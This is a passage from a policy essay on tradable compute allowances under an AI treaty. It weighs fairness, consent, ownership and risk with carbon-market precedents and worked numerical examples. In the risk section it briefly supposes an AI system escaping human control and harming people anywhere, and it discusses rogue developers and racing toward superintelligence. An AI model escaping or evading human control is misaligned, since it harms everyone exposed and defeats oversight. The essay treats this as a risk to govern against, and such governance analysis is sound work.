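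Kyoto did not test the fairness argument, because its allocations followed past emissions and developing countries received no AAUs. Grubb saw large transfers between governments as a way to correct a lopsided division between East and West, but warned that paying the full market price for them might be politically untenable. He thought governments might instead agree on cheaper deals, with the seller reinvesting the money for purposes that both sides accepted. Most buyers of AAUs later insisted on a Green Investment Scheme. The sellers owned their allowances outright, but supply far exceeded demand, so they had little power to refuse conditions, and the money they received looked a lot like aid.

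### Buying a reluctant state's consent

A government that expects to lose from a cap may still agree to it if its share includes allowances it can sell. Many accounts of Kyoto explain Russia's ratification this way, but the timing fits poorly. Russia's surplus looked most valuable in 1997, when the United States was expecting to buy much of it. By the time Russia ratified in 2004, the United States had been out of the protocol for three years, and Grubb had already reported that some models put the price of allowances close to zero. Russia then made little effort to sell its allowances.

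The protocol now depended on Russia's ratification, and the European Union badly wanted the treaty to take effect, so Russia could also seek concessions on joining the World Trade Organization. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to join. President Vladimir Putin said at the same summit that the EU's concessions would help Russia's position on Kyoto.

The Kyoto Protocol offered Russia two separate benefits. Russia's allocation was set at its 1990 level of emissions, so it could join without cutting emissions, even if it never sold any of its surplus. It could also make money by selling that surplus. The first benefit explains Russia's decision to ratify in 2004 at least as well as the second. Hopes of revenue may well have helped the treaty's Russian supporters, but the record doesn't show that Russia would have stayed out without the right to sell.

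Trade had a clearer effect on the United States, which agreed to an emissions cut because it could buy allowances. But the United States never ratified the protocol, so the prospect of trade led it to accept a stricter target in negotiations without securing its lasting participation.

Using allowances to win consent can also conflict with dividing them fairly. If the surplus did help bring Russia in, it went to a country that could block the treaty, while many poorer countries without that power got no allowances. A compute treaty would need the support of countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Allowances used to win their support would not be available to the poorer countries that a population rule favours.

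### A scheme for companies that run AI models

Bornstein and Bedi propose that a single authority give allowances to every company whose computing exceeds a set amount. The scheme would cover only inference, because they fear that a cap on all AI computing would hold back research. The allowances would be free, since companies might otherwise move to places without the scheme. A company could sell its spare allowances or save them, and would face harsh penalties for exceeding its limit.

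The allocation formula is borrowed from carbon markets:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Output is the number of FLOP the company itself uses. The benchmark is the power a reasonably efficient company needs for each FLOP. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the authority could lower it for a company that relied on fossil fuels or abused a monopoly.

Suppose two companies each use 100 units of compute, and the benchmark is 0.9 units of power per unit of compute. Each company receives 90 allowances. The first needs only 0.6 units of power per unit of compute, so it uses 60 allowances and can sell 30. The second needs 1.2, so it has to buy 30.

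Bornstein and Bedi then prove that companies would use fewer FLOP under the scheme. In their model a company gets better results from more computing, but each extra FLOP helps less than the one before. It chooses the amount x that maximises

−x^(−k) − ax + by,

where x^(−k) is the model's error, a is the cost of a FLOP, b is the price of an allowance for one FLOP, and y is the number of FLOP it sells (negative if it buys). Its own use and its sales together cannot exceed its allowance F. Without the scheme, the best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). With it, the best choice is x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is smaller whenever b is above zero. If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, use falls from 10 to about 7.1.

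F does not appear in the second formula, so the independence property holds here too. A company with a large allowance uses the same amount of compute as one with a small allowance and sells more.

But the proof takes the price b as given, and in a real market it would depend on how many allowances the authority issued. If every company in the example received enough for 10 units, none would need to buy, the price would fall to zero and use would stay at 10.

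The allocation formula creates a second difficulty. The proof treats F as fixed, yet the formula gives a company more allowances when it uses more FLOP. For a company exactly at the benchmark, an extra FLOP uses up one FLOP's worth of allowance now and earns the same amount back in a later allocation. The company still has a reason to use less power per FLOP, but it loses most of its reason to run fewer FLOP. This is one of the cases where Hahn and Stavins expect independence to fail. The formula also lets the total grow. If all companies doubled their computing and the benchmark stayed the same, the authority would issue twice as many allowances. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year and bring the total down, but that depends on efficiency improving faster than demand grows.

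Governments would not hold or trade allowances in this scheme, and it includes no arrangement for sales between companies under different authorities. Its most relevant lesson for a treaty is that a country would have a reason to use more compute if its allocation were based on its recent use.

### Plan A's national caps

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, comes closer to a treaty between states. It is a year-by-year scenario built around a set of policies called Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race towards AI that is smarter than humans in every way. They publish their research and monitor each other's data centres. The group gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) account of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo,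 one of the scenario's creators.

The permits are introduced because AI and robots make the economy grow extremely fast even after the slowdown. The participating countries agree to let their production of compute and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. Epoch AI counted about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the cap allows an enormous expansion. Demand is still high enough that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

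According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction the permits and use the proceeds to pay a citizen's dividend. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, puts the dividend at $25,000 a person when it begins in 2033. It then rises with the production of compute.

The caps apply to hardware, so they cover chips for both training and inference. A separate ceiling limits how capable the AI systems may become. In *Plan A*, a list of topics for further research, Larsen (2026) suggests a version that would control capability mainly by limiting compute instead of algorithms, and says it would be easier to enforce. Larsen also names "GPU arms control", in which countries limit the chips they own or acquire, as a possible rival to Plan A. Either would make a compute cap the main safety measure, which it is not in the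 original plan. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that cap-and-trade would also be considered under Plan A for consumer chips if their production roughly doubled.

The caps are national, and each government regulates its own companies. Rodriguez and Cox mention no sales between governments, and the purpose of the caps suggests a reason to forbid at least some of them. Astral Codex Ten warns that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's within ten years. The caps are meant to prevent such a gap, but trade could reopen it if companies in either country could buy the other's permits.

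Other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth, rather than a surplus to sell. Astral Codex Ten considers their participation helpful but not strictly necessary. A comment under *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI* notes that people outside the United States receive a smaller dividend, which the scenario's creators considered more plausible than an equal one. Plan A therefore has the auctions and the dividend that an efficient permit market could provide, but not the equal entitlement that Agarwal and Narain wanted.

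Séb Krier, who worked for the British government in 2018, objects that the plan would create "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning income that exists only because a government has made something scarce. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that no central planner would run the system and that the public could inspect the evidence behind regulators' decisions. This reply addresses secrecy more than rents. Any cap tight enough to restrict compute use creates a rent, and the allocation method only determines who collects it. The government does if permits are auctioned, and the recipients do if permits are given away.

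The hardest part to negotiate may be how to divide the caps between the United States and China, because no obvious rule exists. Dividing them by population would give China about four times the American share. Dividing them by existing stock would favour the United States in compute and China in robots, so each would have reason to reject that rule for one of the two. They would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The two governments could exchange a concession on compute for one on robots, but they might have to bargain again whenever the caps changed. In theory, free trade in permits would make the division easier to settle, because under the independence property it would determine only who paid whom. But the two rivals are unlikely to allow that trade if they accept caps partly to stop each other from getting ahead.

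## The objection that selling turns a fair share into cash

When country B sold its 30 units to country A, each gained 450, but B ended the year with 1,200 in money and no compute. A critic can accept these figures and still object that the treaty gave B half the compute because the parties thought B ought to have it, and after the sale A has it all. The sale serves the parties' purpose well if they wanted B to have an income, but defeats it at any price if they wanted B to be able to build and run its own AI.

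The critic can also question the figures, because "worth" in the example means what each country would pay, and a poor country can't pay much. *Emissions trading ethics* (Dirix, Peeters and Sterckx, 2016) attributes to the philosopher Michael Sandel the more general point that a price reflects people's ability to pay as well as how much they value something. A might use an extra unit to run an advertising system when B would have used its first unit to run one for a hospital, and A would still get the allowance if it offered more.

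The objection is weaker when B would have left the allowances unused. In that case, no hospital loses compute this year, and B gives up only the chance to find a use for them.

### What a national share is for

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research group GovAI, identifies three motives for sharing the benefits of AI with more countries: supporting economic growth in poorer countries, helping those countries control their own technology, and pursuing geopolitical aims, such as winning partners for safety rules. It also distinguishes sharing the resources for developing AI, such as compute, from sharing access to finished systems or the financial proceeds. A tradable allowance starts as a resource, and its holder can turn it into proceeds by selling it.

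If the purpose is growth, money can replace compute and will often do more good. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and many poor countries lack the hardware and reliable internet access needed to run AI systems. A country whose power supply fails every day would gain more from new power lines than from the right to run chips it can't reliably power. It could also spend some of the money on foreign AI services, which companies already sell in most countries.

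Money is a weaker substitute for the ability to build AI. B could use its revenue to buy chips and hire engineers, but under a tight cap it would have to buy back allowances before it could run the chips. Its engineers would also have missed out on practice building AI.

Money also cannot secure independence from foreign suppliers, because a supplier can refuse to sell. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to put pressure on weaker ones. A country that sells its allowances and relies on foreign AI services is exposed to that pressure. But keeping the allowances would give it only limited protection, because an allowance permits a country to run machines but does not supply them. A handful of companies make the chips, and the US government has already shown that it is willing to ration them by country. The self-determination motive is therefore a better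 argument for supplying chips along with the allowances than for banning the sale of allowances.

A treaty can give a country a vote in decisions without giving it any compute. Dennis and colleagues recommend that low- and middle-income countries take part in AI governance decisions generally, including those unrelated to sharing benefits. However, a country's vote may have little influence if it has nothing the others need.

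### Whether an allowance is the seller's to sell

In *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (1994), the philosopher Robert Goodin compared pollution permits to the pardons that the medieval Church sold to sinners. As Dirix and colleagues present the argument, a regulator cannot sell permission to damage nature because it does not own nature. People now alive are stewards of nature and have a duty to protect it for later generations. Goodin adds that the seller's cash is useless if the damage destroys the conditions people need to live.

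Caney and Hepburn (2011), in *Carbon Trading*, reply that a permit gives its holder a temporary right to use the atmosphere, not ownership of it. A cap also limits total use, as a good steward would want. They note that objections to private rights over the atmosphere apply equally to permits that nobody can sell, so these objections are not mainly about trade.

Little of Goodin's argument applies to compute. Allowances exist only because the parties to a treaty created them, so those parties can decide whether holders may sell them. Someone who thinks a particular training run would endanger everyone has a reason to forbid the run, whoever holds the allowances. The point about useless cash is also much weaker, because a country without compute can still spend its money on schools and roads.

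The concern for later generations remains, and its strength depends on how long the seller gives up its rights. Caney and Hepburn's reply relies on permits that expire. If B's government sells one year's allowances, the next government receives a new stock. If it sells 30 years' worth and spends the money before the next election, it has sold allowances that children now at school would have had. Borrowing also burdens later taxpayers, but a later government can repay a debt with money from any source. It can recover allowances under a fixed cap only if somebody is willing to sell.

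### Fees, fines and shared sacrifice

Sandel's objection, first published in 1997, is that trading removes the stigma from pollution. A fine expresses a community's disapproval, while a fee is only a price. *Cashing in on climate change* (Page, 2011) quotes his example of a rich traveller who throws a beer into the Grand Canyon and treats the $100 fine as an expensive dumping charge. Sandel also fears that a market in permits undermines the spirit of shared sacrifice that the world may need to protect the environment.

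Page answers that every act of littering is wrong, whereas some emissions keep people alive. A regulator therefore looks for the best level of emissions and has no reason to condemn every tonne. Dirix and colleagues report another reply, from the political philosopher Simon Caney, who distinguishes people's rights from how they ought to behave. A country that buys permits to avoid cutting its own emissions may lack public spirit without violating anyone's rights.

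Compute resembles litter even less than emissions do. A unit of compute that helps to design a vaccine harms nobody, so a fee is appropriate for ordinary use, and disapproval should be reserved for the training runs that a treaty bans.

The worry about shared sacrifice is harder to dismiss. Without trade, A would be limited to 30 units, but buying B's share lets it avoid that limit completely. The total is still 60, but people in B may conclude that the cap restrains only countries too poor to buy extra allowances. Caney and Hepburn would probably not call this unfair, since in the climate case they see nothing wrong with one party emitting more if another emits that much less and everyone can still meet their basic needs. A compute treaty between rivals is different if each signed it to restrain the other.

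Some evidence suggests that prices can weaken people's sense of obligation. In *Cosmopolitanism, climate change, and greenhouse emissions trading* (2011), Page discusses day care centres in Israel that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, and they continued to after the fines ended, apparently because they had come to see lateness as something they could pay for. Page doubts that findings about individuals apply to emissions markets, and adds that many governments and firms have little concern for the environment in the first place. The findings probably apply even less to compute, because a government that accepts a cap out of fear of its rivals is not acting from a sense of obligation that a price could weaken.

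### Needs that a government should not sell

The philosopher Henry Shue set a limit on trade but did not condemn all of it. His *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) separates the emissions people require for vital needs from those they could do without. According to a later article, *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, the distinction was meant to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels from losing access to energy under schemes such as cap-and-trade. Caney and Hepburn point to a related danger in Shue's work, that a state might sell all "its" permits and leave its citizens without enough for their needs.

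The sale in the example could do the same with compute. B as a whole gains, but its government receives the money while its users lose the compute. A clinic that loses compute is worse off unless the government compensates it. Whole countries can lose too. Wooders and Zissimos, in *The efficiency, equity and politics of emissions permit trading*, construct a model in which tradable permits increase the total benefit to society but may hurt relatively poor countries by making some activities unaffordable.

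It is less clear whether compute has an equivalent of subsistence emissions. People don't need training runs to survive, but if clinics, schools and water companies come to rely on AI, a country will need some minimum of inference almost as much as it needs electricity. That minimum is probably small, and a country could buy it from abroad if its suppliers were reliable. The compute needed for each service may also fall as models become more efficient, much as cheap clean energy has made it easier to meet basic needs without fossil fuels. Shue's argument therefore supports a reserve that governments may not sell, but it gives no reason to stop them from selling the rest.

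If the treaty divides allowances by population, a government receives them because of the people it governs, so it should arguably hold them in trust for those people. Some governments can't be relied on to do that. Caney and Hepburn consider whether other states should trade with a state that meets its people's basic needs but distributes emissions unjustly. They don't settle the question, but they think the answer depends on whether trade helps the people who are treated badly, whether refusing to trade would encourage reform, and how much weight self-determination deserves.

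Banning the sale of compute allowances doesn't put the compute in citizens' hands, and a government that would have stolen the revenue might use the compute to spy on its opponents. Distrust of the government is a reason to watch where the money goes, but not a clear reason to prefer that it keep the compute.

### Consent under poverty

Even a government that serves its people well may be too poor to refuse an offer. In *Cashing in on climate change*, Page argues that many developing countries would have no realistic option but to sell their permits, even if they would rather use them or cancel them in protest. Page's article on cosmopolitanism adds that a trade can benefit both sides and still reinforce their unequal bargaining power and undermine their equal status. Page calls this danger "carbon colonialization". Resources' *One Economist's Thoughts about Moral Concerns over Cap and Trade*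 compares such trades to a poor farmer selling a kidney to a rich person, which may be voluntary without being fair.

The comparison with selling a kidney fits if B's clinics need the compute it sells, but much less well if B would have left the allowances idle. Poverty can still make B desperate enough to accept a low price. If a unit is worth 10 to B and 70 to A, and B sells it for 11, B gains 1 and A gains 59. The deal is unfair, but banning it would leave B worse off. Helping B get a better price, perhaps by letting poor countries bargain together, would address the unfairness directly.

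Page similarly concludes that unequal bargaining power does not make emissions trading illegitimate if, among other conditions, all the countries affected help write the rules and people in poorer countries benefit most from the allocation. Caney and Hepburn find that only the objections about distribution succeed, and that these call for reforming carbon markets instead of abolishing them.

A tight compute cap would put poor sellers in a stronger position than Kyoto's glut of allowances did, although a few very large buyers could still hold the price down.

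### Proceeds without ownership

Even at a fair price, a sale gives B income and leaves the compute with A. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, study this difference between income and ownership among people within an economy. In their model, published in September 2026, output depends on physical capital, which includes compute and robots, and on the instructions that humans or AI give to the machines:

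Y = F(K, G(H, AI)).

Y is output, K is physical capital, H is human mental work, and AI is the software. Machines and instructions are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Once AI can do all essential mental work, instructions become plentiful and the supply of machines limits output. The share of income going to machine owners then approaches 100%.

Growiec and colleagues use the model to compare ways of spreading that income, including Plan A's permits for compute and robots. They treat the permits and the citizen's dividend as equivalent to a tax on capital that funds a basic income. In the fully automated case, if all capital is domestically owned, a capital tax at rate τ multiplies the variance of incomes by (1 − τ)². A 50% tax therefore cuts the variance to a quarter, but it doesn't change who owns the capital. The permits likewise make incomes more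 equal while a small group still owns the machines.

Universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to a share of capital income, reduces both kinds of inequality. Growiec and colleagues warn that its effect on incomes would collapse if people could transfer their holdings or accumulate other people's.

Applying this to countries is an inference, but the A and B example shows the same split. Without trade, A gets 2,550 from its compute and B gets 750, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. After the sale, A has 3,000 and B has 1,200, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Incomes have become more equal in relative terms, but compute has gone from 30 each to 60 for A and none for B. The sale therefore undoes an equal division of the right to use compute, which goes further than leaving ownership concentrated.

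Whether B should mind depends partly on whether the payments will last. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, discuss the fear that a state might stop supporting its citizens once their labour is almost worthless. They also note, as a reason for optimism, that rich countries already support many people whose labour is not considered valuable, especially the elderly. But countries have less protection than citizens, since no world government can tax A on B's behalf. B's income depends on A staying in the treaty, and A might find it easier to leave after years of running most of the world's compute.

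Trammell and Ho rank schemes by how much control they give citizens over capital. A basic income gives the least. A sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns shares and pays out the dividends, gives more, and universal basic capital usually gives more still. For the most control, they imagine giving each citizen some equipment with a "kill switch" for shutting it down. B could gain more control by using its revenue to buy shares in A's AI companies, although A's government might freeze the shares in a dispute.

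They also give three reasons why a state might hand out control of capital instead of cash. People may save too little, the state may be able to manage capital more cheaply, and concentrated control may harm everyone else. The last reason applies most directly to a compute treaty, because it doesn't assume that the seller has made a mistake. If 50 poor countries sell to A, each sale may make sense by itself, but all 50 may still regret how powerful A has become.

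### Lock-in and an asset the country can't use

The gap between A and B could also become permanent. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled a "decisive economic advantage", in which a country uses better AI throughout its economy, reinvests the gains in hardware and so increases its lead. RAND considers falling behind "essentially permanent" once this process takes hold, although competitors converge under some conditions in the model. If B's allowances help A to gain such an advantage, the money from a few years of sales may be poor compensation.

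A ban on sales would do little for B if it couldn't use the allowances anyway. Suppose B has enough electricity for only 5 of its 30 units. With a ban, A uses 30, B uses 5, and 25 stand idle. With trade, A buys the 25 idle units and uses 55. One more unit is then worth 45 to A, so at that price B earns 1,125, which it could spend on power stations. The ban keeps A's lead at 6 to 1 instead of 11 to 1, but only by holding A back. Giving up 1,125 for that smaller lead may be worth it to B if it fears domination by A, but it does nothing for B's standard of living.

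A defender of fair shares can answer that B could lease its allowances to A for a year and then decide again, instead of giving them up permanently. Where a treaty issues new allowances every year, selling one year's allowances already works like such a lease.

A lease also protects B if compute becomes more valuable. In the earlier case where B can use all its units, A's technology might improve until another unit is worth 200 minus the number A already uses. With A using all 60 units, the price would rise from 40 to 140. If B had leased out its 30 units for a year, its next lease would bring in 4,200 instead of 1,200. If B had sold them for ten years at 40 per unit per year, A would keep the difference, and B would have to pay 140 to get back a single unit for a year.

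Leasing also gives B some power over A. B could force A to switch off chips by refusing to renew the lease, which is a weak version of Trammell and Ho's kill switch. This works only if someone enforces the cap, and A would have strong reason to resist if its hospitals and companies depended on those chips.

The right to take the allowances back also does little for a country that has no means of using them. If B leases out its full share for ten years and spends the money on everyday needs, it will still have a legal right to 30 units a year, but it will have no data centres and few engineers who know how to run them.

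## The objection that sold allowances move risk to the buyers

While country B leases out its allowances, country A runs twice as much compute as the treaty allotted it. If compute can cause accidents or help somebody build a weapon, a critic may say that B has transferred its share of the risk to A along with the allowances. Judging this objection requires distinguishing the country that produces a risk from the people who bear it.

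A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whichever country emits it, so trade changes neither the harm nor who suffers it as long as total emissions stay the same. Deschenes and Weber (2025), in *Benefits, Costs, and Distributional Outcomes in an Environmental Market*, contrast greenhouse gases with pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which do different amounts of damage depending on where they are emitted. The benefits of a market in such a pollutant depend on where the regulated plants are, how much each cuts its emissions, and how much damage a tonne from each does.

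Like carbon dioxide emissions, an AI system that escaped human control could harm people anywhere. But the danger from one unit of compute may depend on how much other compute its user has and what the user does with it.

### A test for total risk

Write f(c) for the risk that a user produces with c units of compute. Total risk is then

R = f(c₁) + f(c₂) + … + f(cₙ).

Suppose B would have used all 30 of its units, so total use is 60 with or without the sale. (Selling idle units would also raise total use.) The sale's effect on total risk then depends on the shape of f.

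| Risk from c units | Total before the sale (30 and 30) | Total after the sale (60 and 0) |
|---|---|---|
| c | 60 | 60 |
| c² | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| √c | 11.0 | 7.7 |

The rows use different scales, so only changes within a row are meaningful. If risk is proportional to compute, trade doesn't change the total risk, as with carbon dioxide. Moving units to one large user raises the total if risk rises faster than compute, such as with its square, and lowers it if risk rises more slowly, such as with its square root.

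Trade can also make compute less concentrated. If the treaty had given A 50 units and B 10, and B had bought 20 from A, the sum of their squared holdings would have fallen from 2,600 to 1,800.

The users in the formula can also be companies. If two rival companies in A each run 30 units after the sale, the squared total is still 1,800, and if six companies run 10 each, it is only 600. The treaty's registry would show A holding everything in both cases. Anyone applying the test to accidents therefore needs figures for developers, or even for single training runs, because national totals could be misleading.

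### Careful and careless users

Users may also differ in how much risk they produce with the same amount of compute. If each user has a risk multiplier r, total risk is r_A × f(c_A) + r_B × f(c_B). If f is linear and A is the more careful user, with a multiplier of 1 to B's 2, the sale lowers total risk from 90 to 60. If the multipliers are swapped, the sale raises total risk from 90 to 120.

The shape of f determines how careful the buyer has to be compared with the seller. With the square, total risk falls only if 3,600 × r_A is less than 900 × r_A + 900 × r_B, so A's multiplier has to be less than a third of B's. With the square root, the sale lowers total risk even if A is up to 2.4 times as risky as B.

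The highest bidder may not be the most careful user. A developer that uses much of its compute for testing has less left for earning money, so a reckless rival might outbid it. But the richest developers may also be able to afford the best safety teams. A risk weight would give careful users an advantage in the market, provided that someone could measure how careful each developer is.

Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses made-up numbers to describe a race between two countries to build superintelligence. If the safer country builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If its rival does, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. Changing the winner alters the risk by 10 percentage points, while avoiding the race reduces it by at least 40. If the real numbers are similar, whether the extra compute from a sale makes the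 buyer more likely to race matters more than whether the buyer is the safer country.

### Which shape fits AI

Nobody seems to have measured f for AI, and there are reasons to expect either shape.

Sastry and colleagues note that the general performance of large language models improves predictably with more compute. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in the most capable systems, the last units added to the largest training run could be the most dangerous, and risk would rise faster than compute. But Sastry and colleagues also warn that narrow models trained with little compute can have dangerous capabilities, and cite specialised military AI as a small-scale use that could pose major risks. If a few units are enough to do serious harm, the number of developers matters more than the size of the largest developer.

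Carlsmith gives another reason to worry about the number of developers, which is that their attempts to make their systems safe may fail for different reasons, so a second developer can add to the danger from the first. If each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 19%. The formula adds the two risks and gives 20%, which is close enough when the probabilities are small. If both would fail for exactly the same reason, the chance stays at 10%.

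Risk might also jump once a user has a certain amount of compute. Suppose building something dangerous takes at least 40 units. Before the sale neither country can build it, and afterwards A can. If it takes only 20 units, both countries can build it before the sale and only A can afterwards. The sale therefore creates a danger if the threshold is 40 units and removes one if it is 20. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed, so the threshold could fall from 40 to 20 within a few years.

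The risk from running finished models day to day probably rises roughly in proportion to the compute used, because twice as many requests give people about twice as many chances to misuse a model.

With a per-run threshold, trade no longer changes the total risk from training, because a buyer can carry out more runs but not a bigger one. Suppose the treaty limits each run to 10 units, and the risk from a run is the square of its size. A and B can each carry out three runs at the limit, and each run adds 100, so total risk is 600. After the sale, A can carry out six such runs, and total risk is still 600. The threshold also cuts the total to a third of the 1,800 that two runs of 30 units would have produced.

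The threshold does not address dangers that come from a developer's total compute. A company with 60 units could run twice as many copies of an AI system as a company with 30, or twice as many experiments in search of better algorithms. Carlsmith calculates that at the recent pace of algorithmic progress, a rogue developer with 10% of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, although AI systems that do research could speed it up again. The threshold would therefore have to fall over time, and a country that sold most of its allowances might still be able to build something dangerous later with the few it kept.

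### Who bears the risk

If a country that buys allowances causes a catastrophe, its payment protects neither the seller nor the countries that took no part in the sale.

Suppose the world has 100 countries, risk rises with the square of compute, and each point of risk causes 1 unit of expected harm, spread evenly across countries. The sale adds 1,800 points. A and B each bear 18 units of the added harm and gain 450 from the trade, so both still want it. The other 98 countries bear 1,764 units between them and gain nothing, which leaves the world 900 worse off.

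The other countries accepted a total amount of compute when they signed the treaty, and a defender of trading could reply that they thereby accepted the danger. But a fixed total of compute fixes the total risk only if f is linear and every user is equally careful.

For catastrophic harm, then, the claim that selling allowances moves risk to the buyers is only partly right. The buyer, A, may produce as much risk as the seller, B, would have, or more, or less, but B is still exposed to it.

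The claim fits local harm much better. Data centres put a heavy load on the power grid, and a fire at one can harm the people next door. If the seller would otherwise have used the right to run a million H100s, selling it moves about a gigawatt of demand from the seller's grid to the buyer's. A's government agreed to that, but the people who live beside the new data centre may not have had a say. If A rents chips in B instead of buying allowances, A gets the compute while the power demand and the danger of fire stay in B.

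### Concentrated power

A buyer that never has an accident could still become too powerful. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of governing compute, and Carlsmith names it as the main way limits on AI could do more harm than good.

Carlsmith thinks some limits do not have this effect. A developer that drops out of the race gains no power over anyone. Domestic regulation is also fairly safe, because a regulator can approve AI models without controlling them, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them.

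That separation is harder to keep between rival states. An international inspector may need to know how a new American model works to judge whether it is safe, and Washington would fear that the details would reach Beijing. The rivals might then merge their work into a single project, or one state might use military superiority to enforce the limits on everyone else. Carlsmith worries most about these arrangements.

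National compute shares work against such concentration because they guarantee every country some of the total. A sale can undo that guarantee, so applying Carlsmith's concern to trade is a fairly direct inference. Economists often measure market concentration by adding up the squares of the shares. In the example, the sale raises this sum from 0.5 to 1, the highest possible value. The sum is the squared risk function divided by 60². Someone who fears concentrated power therefore has a reason to treat risk as rising faster than compute, even if the risk of accidents follows a different curve. The country may also be the right unit for measuring this concentration, because a government might be able to take control of several companies' compute.

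Preventing accidents can conflict with preventing the concentration of power. If every extra developer adds its own chance of disaster, having fewer developers is safer but gives each one more power. A treaty that let one very careful country buy all the allowances might minimise accidents but leave the rest of the world dependent on that country's goodwill.

It also matters who buys the allowances. Carlsmith worries that restraint could cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states. In a market open to every government, an authoritarian state would get the allowances if it offered the most, unless the sellers refused.

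But Carlsmith acknowledges that AI development without limits also tends to concentrate power, and slowing it gives countries more time to build checks and balances. If A would have owned 90% of the world's compute without a treaty, a cap with trading might still leave compute more widely spread than no cap. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date.

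### Whether pollution markets harmed the buyers' neighbours

No market in compute allowances exists to test this objection, but markets in air pollution permits offer some evidence on local harm. A factory that buys permits can keep polluting the air its neighbours breathe. Campaigners in California have long argued that those neighbours are mostly poor or belong to ethnic minorities.

Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2011), in *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?*, studied RECLAIM, a market in permits for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide that opened around Los Angeles in 1994. It replaced more than 40 detailed rules and at first covered 392 facilities. The researchers matched each facility with the three most similar ones in the same industry that were still under conventional rules, either because they were elsewhere in California or because they were too small to join. They compared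 how nitrogen oxide emissions changed in the two groups between the early 1990s and 2004–05.

Emissions at the RECLAIM facilities fell by about 20% relative to the matched ones. The size of the reduction had no statistically significant link to the income or ethnicity of nearby residents. A very small number of neighbourhoods had more pollution than they would have had under the old rules, and these were slightly richer and whiter than the average affected neighbourhood.

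These results come from a market that restricted trade. Regulators had divided the region into two zones. Facilities on the coast, where pollution was worse, could buy permits only from each other, while inland facilities could buy from either zone. The study also counted people as affected if they lived within a set distance of a facility, regardless of wind direction. Deschenes and Weber report that Grainger and Ruangmas modelled the wind in 2018 and found that richer areas had gained more, and that Black communities had done better than white ones and Hispanic communities worse. Mansur and Sheriff used a different method of ranking the outcomes in *On the measurement of environmental inequality* and concluded that every demographic group had fared better under trading than under conventional rules.

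Researchers disagree more sharply about California's carbon market, which started in 2013. Carbon dioxide doesn't harm people living nearby, but the chimneys that release it usually also release soot and nitrogen oxides. *Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity* (Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto et al., 2018) compared each facility's average emissions in 2011–12 with those in 2013–15. It found that 52% of facilities had increased their greenhouse gas emissions within the state. Total emissions had fallen mainly because California imported less electricity from carbon-intensive sources such as coal plants.

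The increases were more common near disadvantaged communities, which California defines as the quarter of districts that score worst on pollution and social vulnerability. These communities made up 31% of neighbourhoods where greenhouse gas emissions from nearby facilities had fallen, and 54% of those where emissions of both greenhouse gases and fine soot had risen.

The study shows where emissions rose, but not that trading caused the rise. It had no comparison group, so a growing economy could have produced the same pattern. The cap was also loose at first, and the state gave away more than 90% of the allowances. The study did not test buyers separately. Its closest comparison was between companies that used offsets, which are credits bought for projects outside the cap, and companies that did not. Those that used offsets were larger polluters, but the study found no measurable difference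 in how their emissions changed.

Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2020), in *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Using data from 2008 to 2017, they tested whether the difference in emission trends between 106 facilities in the market and 226 outside it changed after 2012. They then used a weather model to trace more than two million possible paths of the pollution. For the average facility, the market reduced greenhouse gases by 9% a year, fine soot by 5% and nitrogen oxides by 3%. The gap in pollution between disadvantaged and other communities had been widening before 2013. Between 2012 and 2017 it narrowed by 7% a year for fine soot and 10% for nitrogen oxides, which brought it back to roughly its 2008 level.

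The evidence that the gap stopped widening is stronger than the evidence that it narrowed. For fine soot, the change in trend was statistically significant, but the downward trend after 2012 was not. In some disadvantaged parts of Los Angeles County, the gap grew.

The two studies differ partly because they looked at different facilities. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng left out refineries and power stations, since other climate rules also applied to them, and excluded the largest of the remaining emitters. The facilities they studied produced only 5% of California's reported emissions. *Environmental Justice and Carbon Pricing* points out that refineries and power stations accounted for three-quarters of the emissions the market regulated. It also describes two gas-fired power stations and three refineries where carbon emissions had risen. People of colour made up between 58% and 88% of the population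 around each.

The results also depend on how researchers decide who breathes the pollution. Cushing and colleagues counted everyone in neighbourhoods within 2.5 miles of a facility as exposed. When Hernandez-Cortes and Meng replaced their weather model with similar circles around facilities, some of their estimates changed sign.

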